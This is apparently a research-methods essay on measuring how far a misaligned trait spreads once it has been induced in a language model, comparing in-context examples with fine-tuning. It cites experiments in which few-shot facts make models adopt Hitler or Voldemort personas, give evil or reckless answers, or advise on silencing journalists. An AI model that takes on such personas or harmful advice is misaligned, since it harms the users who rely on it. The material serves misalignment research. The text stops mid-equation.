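Llama 3.3 70B began identifying as Hitler more than half the time at about six facts, and did so nearly all the time with fifteen. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53 as the persona took hold, then to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts. The size of this drop depended on the choice of unrelated questions. On a broader set of 38 questions, many of them about AI and society, the score fell only from about 91 to about 74.

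Other models and characters had very different dose curves. GPT-4.1 levelled off at an identity rate of about 90%, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama did, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant. Berczi and colleagues also used the Terminator, a killing machine in the film set in 1984 and a protector in the one set in 1995. After 32 examples from 1984, Llama gave evil responses about 30% of the time, while GPT-4.1 did so about 44% of the time after one example. A researcher could not match a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a strength of 20% on that trait by using fewer examples, because a single example already produces a stronger effect.

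The datasets on German cities, Israeli dishes and old bird names produced essentially no change of persona with up to 90 examples in the context, although they come from the same fine-tuning experiments as the Hitler facts. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can only move a model to a character that its original training data already describe well. A follow-up by Kim, Berczi and Ududec supports the general pattern across nine personas and thirteen models. Adoption rose along an S-shaped curve and passed 50% with between three and ten facts. Harmless personas reached full adoption with almost no misalignment, so a fall in alignment can only measure the spread of a persona with harmful views.

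Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for such curves. They treat the examples in a prompt as evidence. The model begins with a low degree of belief that it should answer as a certain persona, and each example raises that belief. If p is the probability of an answer that fits the persona and N is the number of examples, then

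log [p / (1 − p)] = b + γN^(1−α).

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero when p is 50%. The constant b is the log-odds with no examples, and it is negative for a trait the model rarely shows. The constant γ is the weight of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly further examples lose their value. The full formula has one more term, for a vector that a researcher adds to the model's activations. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

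N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose that b is −6, γ is 2.45 and α is 0.5. These values are invented, but they put the halfway point at six examples, as in the Hitler experiment.

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the persona | 0.2% | 7% | 25% | 37% | 50% | 62% | 72% | 85% | 97% |

The evidence accumulates at a steady or slightly slowing rate, but most of the visible change happens between four and ten examples. Near the middle of that range, one more example adds about 12 percentage points to the prompted model's strength. If the fine-tuned model has a strength of 56%, no number of examples will bring the prompted model within five points of it.

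By the same formula, one more example at the halfway point changes the probability by about (1 − α)|b| / (4N*), which is 12.5 points in the table. If the halfway point were at 60 examples instead of six, with the same b and α, the change would be only 1.25 points. Prompt strength is therefore easier to adjust precisely in models that need many examples. Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B began to match a persona after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more, so precise matching may be hardest in the more capable models.

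Their evidence for the formula is strong within its range. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of how a psychopath, a narcissist or one of three other personas would answer questions of the form "is this something you would say?", and measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On held-out data, predicted probabilities correlated with the model's actual ones at 0.98, and predicted halfway points correlated with actual ones at 0.97. But the held-out data came from other strengths of the added vector, not from other personas, so a researcher with a new trait still has to measure several doses before using the formula to locate the jump. The answers were also single words, whereas a page of medical advice can be reckless in many ways and degrees.

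Contrary examples could fill in the missing values. In the derivation, a contrary example cancels one trait example, while the discount for repetition depends on the total number of examples. With the values in the table, nine trait examples and one contrary example would give 55%, which lies between the results for six and seven trait examples. This prediction still needs to be checked, because Bigelow and colleagues tested only consistent sets of examples in their persona experiments. A simpler method is to swap one example for another, since some facts probably reveal more about a character than others.

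Berczi, Kim and colleagues extend this approach to fine-tuning. They propose that the log-odds of a persona are the sum of a starting value, a shift from fine-tuning and a shift from the context. If that were exactly right, a given number of training steps would shift the log-odds as much as some number of examples in the context. They have not yet fitted this formula to runs that vary both steps and examples together.

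### What a rate of 50% can hide

Two models that each give reckless answers to half of the medical questions can differ in where they are reckless. One may be reckless half the time on every question, while the other is always reckless about medication and never about symptoms. The second model has learned something narrower, so we have no reason to expect its recklessness to spread to questions about ladders or savings in the same way.

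To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to ask each question more than once. Suppose a model answers each of 256 questions ten times. If it is reckless half the time on every question, it would give four to six reckless answers to most questions, and all ten or none to only about one question in 500. If it is always reckless on half the questions and never reckless on the rest, it would give all ten or none to every question.

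Even two answers per question are informative. If r is the overall rate and v is the variance of the rates of individual questions, the two answers to a question should agree with probability

1 − 2r(1 − r) + 2v.

Suppose the overall rate is 50%. If the answers agree on half of the questions, v is zero and all the questions have the same rate. If they agree on every question, each question always gets the same verdict. If they agree on 70% of questions, v is 0.1, or a standard deviation of about 32 points between questions.

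An average over several characters can hide the same thing. Sturgeon and colleagues used the method of Berczi and colleagues on fifteen historical characters. The average identity rate rose from 10.4% with six facts to 25.1% with ten and 50.4% with 32, with no sign of a jump. But the model adopted the identities of the more famous characters 80% to 100% of the time and those of the more obscure ones not at all. The published margin of error, ±17.8 points, implies that the characters' rates had a standard deviation of more than 30 points. If every character had a true rate of 50% and 25 independent answers, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points.

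Two models with the same average strength can differ in average spread because spread need not rise in proportion to strength. Suppose a model's alignment score falls by 60 points when it fully adopts a character, but by only 10 points when it adopts the character half the time. A prompted model that fully adopts five out of ten characters and ignores the rest has an average strength of 50% and an average fall of 30 points. A fine-tuned model that adopts each of the ten half the time also has an average strength of 50%, but its average fall is 10 points. The two methods therefore look very different, even though they have the same effect on any character they show equally strongly. The remedy is to match strength separately for each character or trait, and to compare the rates on individual questions as well as the average.

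Two runs that both score near the top of the scale on matching questions such as "who are you?" may also be far apart on a test where scores have more room to differ. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues made GPT-4.1 play Voldemort by several methods, and it claimed to be him almost equally often with 32 in-context examples, with a system prompt and with fine-tuning. Asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it refused in the sample answer from the prompt with examples and gave advice in the samples from the other methods. On more demanding questions about identity, the system prompt did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Scores also depended heavily on how the questions were worded. On one item, about whether the model justified its claims from within the character's world, the score was 0.94 with a leading question and 0.55 with an open one.

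### Pairing the runs

Once there are several runs of each method, the researcher has to decide which ones to compare. Mukherjee and colleagues used a good procedure for this, although they compared two forms of fine-tuning, one that changed only the first three layers of the network and one that changed only the last three. Their procedure can be adapted to prompting and fine-tuning as follows.

1. Fix the base model, the trait, the training task, the test questions and the judge.
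2. Measure the strength of every run, and leave the results on spread unopened.
3. Choose a tolerance, such as two percentage points.
4. Find as many pairs within that tolerance as possible, without using any run twice. If there are several ways to do this, choose the one with the smallest total difference in strength.
5. Compare the spread of the two runs in each pair.
6. Repeat the pairing with a tighter tolerance and a looser one.

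Pairing on strength alone prevents the researcher from choosing partners that give the result they want. When twenty candidates are within the tolerance, some will have unusually high or low spread by chance, and even an honest researcher may find a reason to prefer them. If one prompt were paired with ten fine-tuned models, any chance deviation in its spread would count ten times, so no run may be used twice.

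Pairing the closest runs first can leave usable runs unpaired. Suppose two prompted models have strengths of 50% and 53%, and two fine-tuned models have strengths of 52% and 54.5%. The closest pair is 53% with 52%, but the remaining two are then 4.5 points apart, which is outside the tolerance. Pairing 50% with 52%, and 53% with 54.5%, keeps all four runs.

Mukherjee and colleagues also required the two runs in a pair to have the same number of examples and passes, the same batch size and weight decay, and the same method of updating the weights. Only the learning rate, which acted as the dose, could differ. A comparison with prompts cannot be so strict, because a prompt has no batch size, but the examples for both methods can at least come from the same pool.

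Allowing a difference in strength of up to two points, they paired 302 of the 864 early-layer runs with 302 of the 551 late-layer runs. The median difference within a pair was 0.39 points, or one answer out of 256. For each of the other subjects on which they had tested both models, they subtracted the early-layer model's rate of unsafe advice from the late-layer model's. A negative number means that training the late layers spread the trait less.

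| Tolerance and strength | Pairs | Comparisons | Median difference in spread | Late layers spread the trait less in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point, any strength | 235 | 1,132 | −1.39 points | 60.9% |
| 2 points, any strength | 302 | 1,450 | −1.95 points | 63.2% |
| 5 points, any strength | 350 | 1,667 | −2.35 points | 65.3% |
| 2 points, both runs at 50% or more | not given | 376 | −28.23 points | 94.4% |

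The tolerance made little difference, but the strength at which the runs matched made a large one. Across all pairs, the choice of layers seems to make a difference of about two points, but among runs that had learned the trait well, the difference is 28 points.

The overall median is so small because nearly three quarters of the comparisons involve at least one run with a strength below 50%. A model that gives little unsafe advice about medicine usually gives little about cooking either, whichever layers the training changed, so the runs being compared can hardly differ in spread. At the extreme, two runs with tiny learning rates have both learned nothing, so they match exactly in strength and spread, and each such pair pulls the median towards zero.

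Whether prompting or fine-tuning spreads a trait further, and by how much, may depend on the strength at which the two are matched. The difference could be undetectable at 20% and large at 80%. A researcher should therefore report the difference in several bands of strength, chosen before looking at the results on spread, and give the number of pairs in each band. Someone who wants to know what thorough training does should look at the high bands, even if most of the pairs are in the low ones.

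The 1,450 comparisons also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 296 pairs. The same two models can be compared once for each other subject, and an unusual model affects all of its comparisons. Of the 302 pairs, 228 are from Qwen2.5-14B. The median was negative in all five models, ranging from −1.18 points for Falcon Mamba-7B to −7.06 for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Runs that only look equal

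Mukherjee and colleagues point out that equal measured rates do not guarantee equal true rates. Matching can make the measurement errors systematic through regression to the mean, in which case they do not average out over many pairs as purely random errors would.

*A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* describes regression to the mean in medical trials, where patients with extreme scores at one visit tend to have less extreme scores at the next. Each measurement is the sum of a true value and a chance error, and an extreme score is often partly due to an error that won't recur. The true value therefore tends to lie closer to the group's average than the measured value does. According to *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing*, the effect is stronger for more extreme scores and for less reliable tests.

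When a researcher pairs runs from two groups with different averages, the pull acts in opposite directions. Suppose that the prompted runs have an average strength of 40% and the fine-tuned runs 90%. Within each group, the true strengths have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points, which is about what 256 questions give at a rate of 70%. (This ignores the ceiling at 100%, which would complicate the arithmetic.) The reliability, meaning the share of the variation in measured strength that is real, is

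10² / (10² + 3²) = 0.917.

Now take one run from each group, both measured at 70%. Their expected true strengths are

prompted: 40 + 0.917 × (70 − 40) = 67.5%

fine-tuned: 90 + 0.917 × (70 − 90) = 71.7%.

The fine-tuned model is about 4 points stronger, even though the pair looks perfectly matched. If spread rises by about one point for each point of strength, fine-tuning will seem to spread the trait about 4 points further when the two methods spread it equally at equal strength. Adding more pairs will not correct this, because they all err in the same direction.

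The expected gap equals one minus the reliability, multiplied by the distance between the group averages. Here that is 0.083 × 50, or about 4.1 points. The gap would be 10 points if the error were 5 points, as it is with 100 questions at a rate of 50%, and half a point if the error were 1 point.

Researchers who evaluate public programmes have the same difficulty when they match participants with non-participants on an earlier outcome. According to *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*, such matching reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others. *A Quasi-Experimental Study of the Effects of Pre-Kindergarten Education on Pediatric Asthma*, citing earlier work, states that the bias is likely to be larger when the groups start further apart and when repeated measurements agree poorly.

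The remedy is to measure the paired models again on fresh questions. The errors in the second measurement don't depend on how the pairs were chosen, so they do average out. In the example, the prompted models would average about 67.5% and the fine-tuned ones about 71.7%, which would reveal the hidden gap. The researcher could then lower the fine-tuned models' dose slightly and measure again. Keeping only the pairs that still agree on the fresh questions would be a mistake, since that again selects pairs whose errors happen to make them look equal.

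The researcher can also correct for any gap in strength that remains after pairing. *Statistical matching for conservation science* notes that matching usually reduces differences between groups without eliminating them, and that researchers often then use regression to adjust for the rest. If the fine-tuned models are 4 points stronger and each point of strength adds 0.8 points of spread, the researcher subtracts 3.2 points from their spread before comparing. An error in the 0.8 estimate makes the correction less accurate, but with a gap this small the effect is minor.

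Avoiding the problem when choosing the doses is better still. The bias depends on the distance between the group averages, which depend on the doses tested. The researcher can use a few trial runs to find the doses of each method that give about 70%, then make all the main runs near those doses. Both groups will then have about the same average, so regression to the mean will pull them towards the same value.

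### When the ranges do not overlap

Sometimes no runs can be paired. If the prompted runs reach at most 76% and the weakest fine-tuned run reaches 85%, no prompted run will match a fine-tuned one under any usefully tight tolerance. Statisticians call the range that both groups cover the region of common support. *The impact of in-situ urbanization on residents' health* describes the usual practice of excluding cases outside that region and cautions that excluding too many can make the final estimates less accurate.

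Researchers who study language models, unlike those who study patients or towns, can often create the missing cases. Shorter training or a lower learning rate will reduce the fine-tuned models' strength on the training task. More examples, or an instruction together with examples, may increase the prompted models' strength. For GPT-4.1 and the Hitler facts, the ranges partly overlap. The prompted model levelled off at about 90%, so it could match the model fine-tuned for two passes (71%) but not the one fine-tuned for five (99%).

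Lowering the fine-tuning dose may not produce a model that behaves like a weaker copy of a thoroughly trained one. Contrary examples undid much more of the damage after two passes of training than after five. The researcher should therefore describe a match at 71% as a comparison between prompting and light fine-tuning.

Dropping the cases that cannot be matched also changes which cases the result covers. In the experiments of Sturgeon and colleagues, 32 facts in the prompt never made the model identify as some of the obscure characters, while fine-tuning brought the average identity rate across all fifteen characters close to 100%. Only the famous characters could supply matched pairs at any substantial strength. A comparison based on those pairs would not show how a trait spreads when the model knows little about the character beforehand. The researcher should report how many runs dropped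 out on each side, and for which characters or traits.

The two methods can occasionally be compared even when their runs don't overlap in strength. Suppose the prompted model gives reckless answers to 60% of medical questions and 35% of other questions, while the fine-tuned model gives them to 90% and 30%. The prompted model shows the trait less on the training task but more elsewhere. If spread rises with strength for both methods, strengthening the prompt or weakening the training could only widen the gap elsewhere, so prompting spreads this trait further at any strength between 60% and 90%. More often, the stronger model also has the greater spread, and this argument can't determine which method spreads the trait further at equal strength.

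For some traits, a prompt has no measurable effect at any dose, as with the old bird names. The prompted and fine-tuned models can then have equal strength only at zero, where there is nothing to compare. The researcher can still report that fine-tuning produced the trait and prompting did not, but this compares the two methods on equal data, not at equal strength.

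## Plotting spread against strength

Plotting spread against strength uses every run, including those without a match, whereas matched pairs cover only the strengths that a prompted run and a fine-tuned run happen to share. The plot can also show whether the gap in spread between the two methods changes as the trait gets stronger.

### Drawing the plot

The researcher varies the dose of each method from zero to the highest at which the model stays coherent. For fine-tuning, that might mean trying a dozen learning rates. For prompting, it might mean using zero to sixty in-context examples, with several different selections at each number. Each run is one point on a plot, with strength on the horizontal axis and spread on the vertical axis. It is best to draw a separate plot for each subject outside medicine, because an average over cooking, home repairs and money can hide a gap in only one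 of them.

The zero dose also belongs on the plot. A prompt with no examples and a training run with no steps both leave the model unchanged, so the two methods start from the same point and can differ only at higher doses.

On ordinary percentage axes, the points for one method usually form a curve, since neither rate can go below 0% or above 100%. Probits remove much of the bend. The probit of a rate p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, a rate of 84% has a probit of about 1, and a rate of 16% has a probit of about −1. A straight line on this scale has the form

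Φ⁻¹(spread) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(strength).

The intercept α is the probit of the spread when strength is 50%. The slope β is the change in spread, in probits, for each one-probit increase in strength.

Suppose the researcher in the running example trains the reckless medical adviser at a dozen learning rates, and the points lie close to a line with slope 0.57 and intercept −0.99. In percentages, that line gives the following values.

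| Strength on medical questions | 1% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread on the fine-tuning line | 1% | 10% | 16% | 20% | 27% | 40% | 53% |

The prompted model had a strength of 60%, which is a probit of 0.25. The line gives −0.99 + 0.57 × 0.25 = −0.85, or a spread of 20%, which matches the model's observed spread. The fine-tuned model, with a strength of 90% and a spread of 40%, is also on the line. The difference in strength therefore accounts for the entire original gap in spread, and there is no sign that either method spreads the trait further at equal strength.

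If the prompted model had shown a spread of 30%, its probit would have been −0.52, about 0.32 above the line. Prompting would then have spread the trait further than fine-tuning at that strength, even though the prompted model would still have given reckless advice outside medicine less often than the fine-tuned one.

### Origins in image classification

The method comes from research on image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into categories. A classifier is usually less accurate on photographs from a new source. Researchers had proposed many techniques to prevent this, and typically judged a technique successful if it raised accuracy on the new photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, objected that a classifier that does better on the original photographs tends to do better on new ones even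 without such a technique.

They tested 204 classifiers, most of them trained on a standard collection called ImageNet. For the 78 that used no special technique, accuracy on the original test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a newly collected one, once they had put both on a logit scale, a close relative of the probit. They defined a classifier's effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy predicted by the line.

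For the hypothetical prompted model with a spread of 30%, the equivalent figure is 10 percentage points. Most of the special techniques gave no effective robustness on natural photographs. Training on much more varied data sometimes gave some, but the gains on newly collected test sets were small. One classifier trained on 11,000 categories was 2.1 points above the line, and another trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it.

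Taori and colleagues fitted the line to the ordinary classifiers only, so that the techniques being tested would not influence the fit. Someone comparing prompting with fine-tuning can likewise fit the line to the fine-tuned runs only, then see where the prompted runs fall relative to it.

They also found that a classifier can be above the line and still do badly. On a test that used the worst of several neighbouring video frames, classifiers trained to resist deliberately distorted images were 6.7 points above the line on average. But for one common network design, this training lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points, because it also made the classifiers worse at ordinary photographs. Similarly, a prompted model's height above the fine-tuning line measures how much further the trait spreads at equal strength, but not how often users would meet it.

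In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the finding to more than 3,000 models, plotting accuracy on the probit scale. They trained 1,060 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and tested them on a later re-creation of it. A single line explained 99.7% of the variation. Methods that predate deep learning fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it.

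Their explanation starts from a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of an image's features and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. If the totals for each class follow a bell curve with mean m (on the correct side of zero) and standard deviation s, the accuracy is Φ(m/s), so its probit is m/s, the ratio of signal to noise. If the new images have 0.7 times the signal and the same noise, every classifier's probit falls to 0.7 times its old value, so all the classifiers lie on a line with a slope of 0.7. The new images may also differ in some random direction, but when there are very many features, such a direction is almost at right angles to any given set of weights and barely affects the total. A classifier can fall off the line if it has information about how the new images differ, for example from earlier training on other data.

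A similar argument produces a line for traits. Suppose that a model has a single level of recklessness t, and that it answers a question recklessly whenever t exceeds the question's threshold. If the thresholds of medical questions follow a bell curve with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and those of other questions one with mean m₂ and standard deviation s₂, then

Φ⁻¹(strength) = (t − m₁)/s₁ and Φ⁻¹(spread) = (t − m₂)/s₂.

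Eliminating t gives a line with slope s₁/s₂ and intercept (m₁ − m₂)/s₂. Both depend only on the questions, so any method that works by raising t must fall on the same line. This is a mathematical form of Berczi and colleagues' suggestion that prompting and fine-tuning act on one underlying belief state. A prompted model clearly off the fine-tuning line would be evidence against that suggestion. In the running example, a slope of 0.57 would mean that thresholds vary 1.75 times as much outside medicine as within it.

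In some plots, the points do not fall along a line. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. Among the models that were 95% accurate on slides from those hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data.

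The choice of test questions can also bend the line. One of Taori and colleagues' test sets consisted of photographs that a particular network had misclassified. Classifiers weaker than that network scored close to chance, while stronger ones improved steeply, so the plot had a sharp kink at the network's own accuracy. A researcher who measures spread with questions chosen because one fine-tuned model answered them badly could produce a similar kink, which is a reason to look at the points before fitting anything to them.

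### Prompted and fine-tuned models on one plot

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) plots prompted and fine-tuned models together, although it measures accuracy, not traits. The researchers tested over 350 models on questions about short passages of text. The training task was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The other 15 sets included questions about news stories, product reviews, film plots and medical articles. The score, F1, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. Some models were fine-tuned on SQuAD, some had one or four SQuAD examples in the prompt, and some had no examples.

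Prompted models, with or without examples, lay well above the trend for the fine-tuned models. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model prompted with examples, but about the same on the other datasets. As the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024, the GPT-type models' SQuAD scores improved but their effective robustness fell.

The result did not hold on every dataset. On a set of quiz-show questions accompanied by search results, prompting kept its advantage in only two of the larger models. On new questions about Wikipedia articles, all the models did about as well as they had on SQuAD, so no method could do much better than the others.

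Part of the gap may also come from how the models produced their answers. Standard fine-tuning added a component that selects a stretch of the passage as the answer, while the prompted models wrote their answers word by word. Models that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned to write their answers were more robust than those with the added component.

There is good reason to doubt that the finding carries over to traits. If it did, prompting would spread a trait further than fine-tuning at equal strength. A model can answer questions about film plots without seeing a SQuAD example, because its original training taught it to. Fine-tuning on SQuAD may specialise the model and weaken some of that general ability, which would put it below the prompted trend. An assistant that has been neither prompted nor fine-tuned to be reckless gives almost no reckless advice on any subject, so fine-tuning has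 no general recklessness to weaken, and a prompted model's reckless advice about ladders has to come from the prompt.

Work on image classifiers also shows that when models have learned from different data, the choice of test for the horizontal axis can change which ones look more robust. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with classifiers trained on captioned photographs from another collection in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. The caption-trained models seemed more robust when the axis showed accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it showed accuracy on the captioned photographs. A test drawn from the other group's training data understates how much a model has learned, so the model's point moves to the left and it looks unusually good for its accuracy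 on that test.

They fix this by using two horizontal axes, one for each source of training data, and fitting a plane instead of a line. In a comparison of models trained on ImageNet with models trained on CIFAR-10, this cut the ImageNet models' apparent advantage on one test from 3.9 points to 0.6.

The same thing could happen with a trait. Suppose the prompt's examples are mostly about medication and the fine-tuning examples mostly about symptoms. If the strength test is also mostly about symptoms, it will understate the prompted model's strength, and prompting will seem to spread the trait further than it does. Drawing both sets of examples from the same pool avoids the problem. Otherwise, the researcher can measure strength on both kinds of question and fit a plane, as Shi and colleagues did.

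### The lines for unsafe advice and sycophancy

Mukherjee and colleagues applied the method to traits. They fine-tuned five models: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which has a different architecture from the rest. For each pair of training task and other subject, they fitted the probit equation above to the runs' strength and spread.

| Trait | Training tasks | Other subjects tested | Combinations |
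|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | Medicine; extreme sports | Each other, cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself, social advice | 10 |
| Sycophancy | Law; medicine | Each other, finance, security, sports | 8 |

A separate line fitted to each model typically explained 93% of the variation in spread for unsafe advice and 97% for sycophancy. More surprisingly, runs from all five models fell near a common line. This common line explained at least 90% of the variation in all ten combinations for unsafe advice and in the four where sycophancy was taught with legal questions. It explained 97% for unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself.

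These figures are high partly because the runs cover a wide range. The lowest learning rates taught the models almost nothing, while some other runs gave unsafe advice nearly every time, and over that range even a rough trend explains much of the variation. As a harder test, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth model's spread from its strength. They scored the predictions with a version of R² that is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the fifth model's average spread, and negative for worse ones.

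| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median R² for the model left out | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with a negative R² | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Median size of the prediction error | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |

The most striking failure was OLMo's spread from extreme sports to cooking, where R² was −6.81 and the typical error was 14.3 percentage points. R² was so low partly because OLMo's rate of unsafe cooking advice hardly varied, so there was little variation to explain. OLMo was also unusual in its spread from extreme sports to medicine, with a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

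An error of 10 points is large for a comparison with prompting. In the running example, a prompted model with a spread of 30% would be 10 points above the fine-tuning line. If the line had been fitted to other models, that gap would be no bigger than the usual error from switching models, so it would not be evidence of an effect of prompting. The researcher therefore needs to fit the line to fine-tuned versions of the same model that receives the prompts.

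Replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) mainly moved a model along the line, as did changing the learning rate, training time or weight decay. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the rank from 1 to 256. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13 for any one subject, as did the slopes for different amounts of weight decay. A difference of 0.13 is small but not negligible, since raising the slope in the running example from 0.57 to 0.70, with the same intercept, would raise the spread at 90% strength from 40% to 46%.

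The choice of which layers to train had a larger effect. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself, the slope was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. Training the last three gave the lower slope in all ten combinations of subjects, and in 48 of the 50 cases when each model had a separate line. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers typically gave slopes 0.28 lower than training the whole network. Training only the first three sometimes gave a steeper slope than training the whole network. For example, the slopes for OLMo and spread from medicine to extreme sports were 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for the whole network and 0.69 for the last three.

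For sycophancy, by contrast, strength and spread were roughly equal whichever layers the training changed, as if every subject were part of the training task. The effect of layers on unsafe advice is unlikely to be a quirk of the judge, because Mukherjee and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model to answer SQuAD questions and scored it against reference answers instead of using a judge.

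### Fine-tuning has no single line

Other changes to training can move a model much further from the usual line. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn a harmful narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned if its training includes a KL divergence penalty. Ordinary training tends towards general misalignment, which they found has a lower loss and is less sensitive to small disturbances than narrow misalignment.

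*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) reports both the narrow and the general effect of several kinds of training. The table gives its results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice.

| Training | Misaligned answers on medical questions | Misaligned answers on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.7% | 19.8% |
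| With a penalty on KL divergence from the original model | 35.8% | 1.6% |
| With an "evil assistant" system prompt during training only | 52.5% | 9.8% |
| With 5% selected safe examples added | 52.4% | 1.5% |

The penalty weakened the trait on medical questions, but that alone cannot explain the large drop on general questions. If ordinary fine-tuning followed a line with a slope of 0.57, reducing strength from 51.7% to 35.8% would leave 14% of the general answers misaligned, not the observed 1.6%. Adding safe examples reduced the general rate by more than 90% while strength stayed the same, so that comparison does not depend on an assumed line. The exact figures are uncertain because each row comes from a single run and the general test had only eight questions, in three formats each, but the largest differences are too big to be due to chance alone.

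The safe examples were ordinary helpful answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. Lowering the dose of fine-tuning by mixing in good examples may therefore reduce the spread without changing the strength, depending on which examples are used. The resulting line would then differ from the one produced by lowering the learning rate.

The system prompt used in training may also matter. Zhao and colleagues trained models under 15 system prompts and tested whether the behaviour learned under each one also appeared under the others. The further a prompt had moved the model's internal activations from their default state, the more the behaviour tended to stay with that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B. They measured spread to other prompts, not to other tasks, but the system prompt could affect both, so a careful experiment would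 keep it fixed during training.

Fine-tuning therefore has no single line to compare prompting against. A prompted model might lie below the line for training the whole network but above the line for training only the last three layers. Anyone comparing the two methods has to name the training recipe, and the most informative choice is usually the recipe people use in practice.

Mukherjee and colleagues did not test prompting, so it is unknown where prompted models would fall on these plots. The closest method they tested was activation steering, which also leaves the weights unchanged. The slopes for steering were noisy and showed no consistent trend across layers.

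In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of prompting and training on the same scale. They induced 24 traits in up to three models with system prompts, eight in-context examples, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They then measured the change in the taught trait and in all the others, which shows spillover into other traits rather than how far the taught trait spreads. The average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the taught one.

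Runs with a larger change in the taught trait generally had more spillover, and this was true within every method, so comparisons need to control for strength in prompted models as much as in trained ones. But the rank correlation was only 0.45, and each combination of trait, method and model had a single run at a single dose, which is too little data to draw a separate curve for each method and trait.

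### Testing whether the lines differ

Once both methods have enough runs, a regression can estimate the two lines together. Let x be the probit of a run's strength and y the probit of its spread, and let P be 1 for a prompted run and 0 for a fine-tuned one. The model is

y = a + bx + cP + dPx + error.

- a is the intercept of the fine-tuning line, the probit of its spread at 50% strength.
- b is the slope of the fine-tuning line.
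- c is the height of the prompting line above the fine-tuning line at 50% strength.
- d is the slope of the prompting line minus the slope of the fine-tuning line.

At any strength x, the gap between the methods is c + dx. If c and d are both zero, the two methods share a line. If only d is zero, the lines are parallel, and prompting spreads the trait further (or less far) by the same number of probits at every strength. If d is not zero, the gap varies with strength, and the method that spreads the trait further may also change.

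If a = −0.99, b = 0.57, c = 0.30 and d = 0.13, the prompting line has an intercept of −0.69 and a slope of 0.70.

| Strength | 1% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread on the fine-tuning line | 1% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Spread on the prompting line | 1% | 15% | 30% | 58% |

The lines meet at about 1%, where both doses are close to zero, and move apart as the trait gets stronger. Different slopes are more natural than parallel lines because both methods start from the same untouched model. If the regression lines are far apart at a dose of zero, at least one of the true relationships is probably curved, and a straight line is the wrong shape for it.

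The coefficient c gives the gap at 50% strength even if no run was near 50%, so it is easy to misread. When most runs are between 70% and 95%, it is better to subtract the probit of 80% (0.84) from every x before fitting, so that c gives the gap at 80%. The researcher should report the gap, with its margin of error, at several strengths that both methods reached. With few runs, even a large gap may not be statistically significant, so only a narrow margin of error around zero supports the conclusion that the methods spread the trait equally.

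The margin of error should also reflect how many independent runs there are. Ten copies saved from one training run share the same data and random starting point, and ten prompts built from the same few examples are almost as closely related. A simple way to allow for this is to recalculate the gap many times, each time drawing whole training runs and whole families of prompts at random with replacement, and see how much the gap varies.

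Errors in measuring strength cause a less obvious problem, because they make slopes too shallow. An error in spread moves a point up or down, which adds scatter but doesn't tilt the line on average. An error in strength moves a point sideways. Because of regression to the mean, the runs furthest to the right are usually weaker than they look and those furthest to the left stronger, which flattens the line. On average,

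estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + E),

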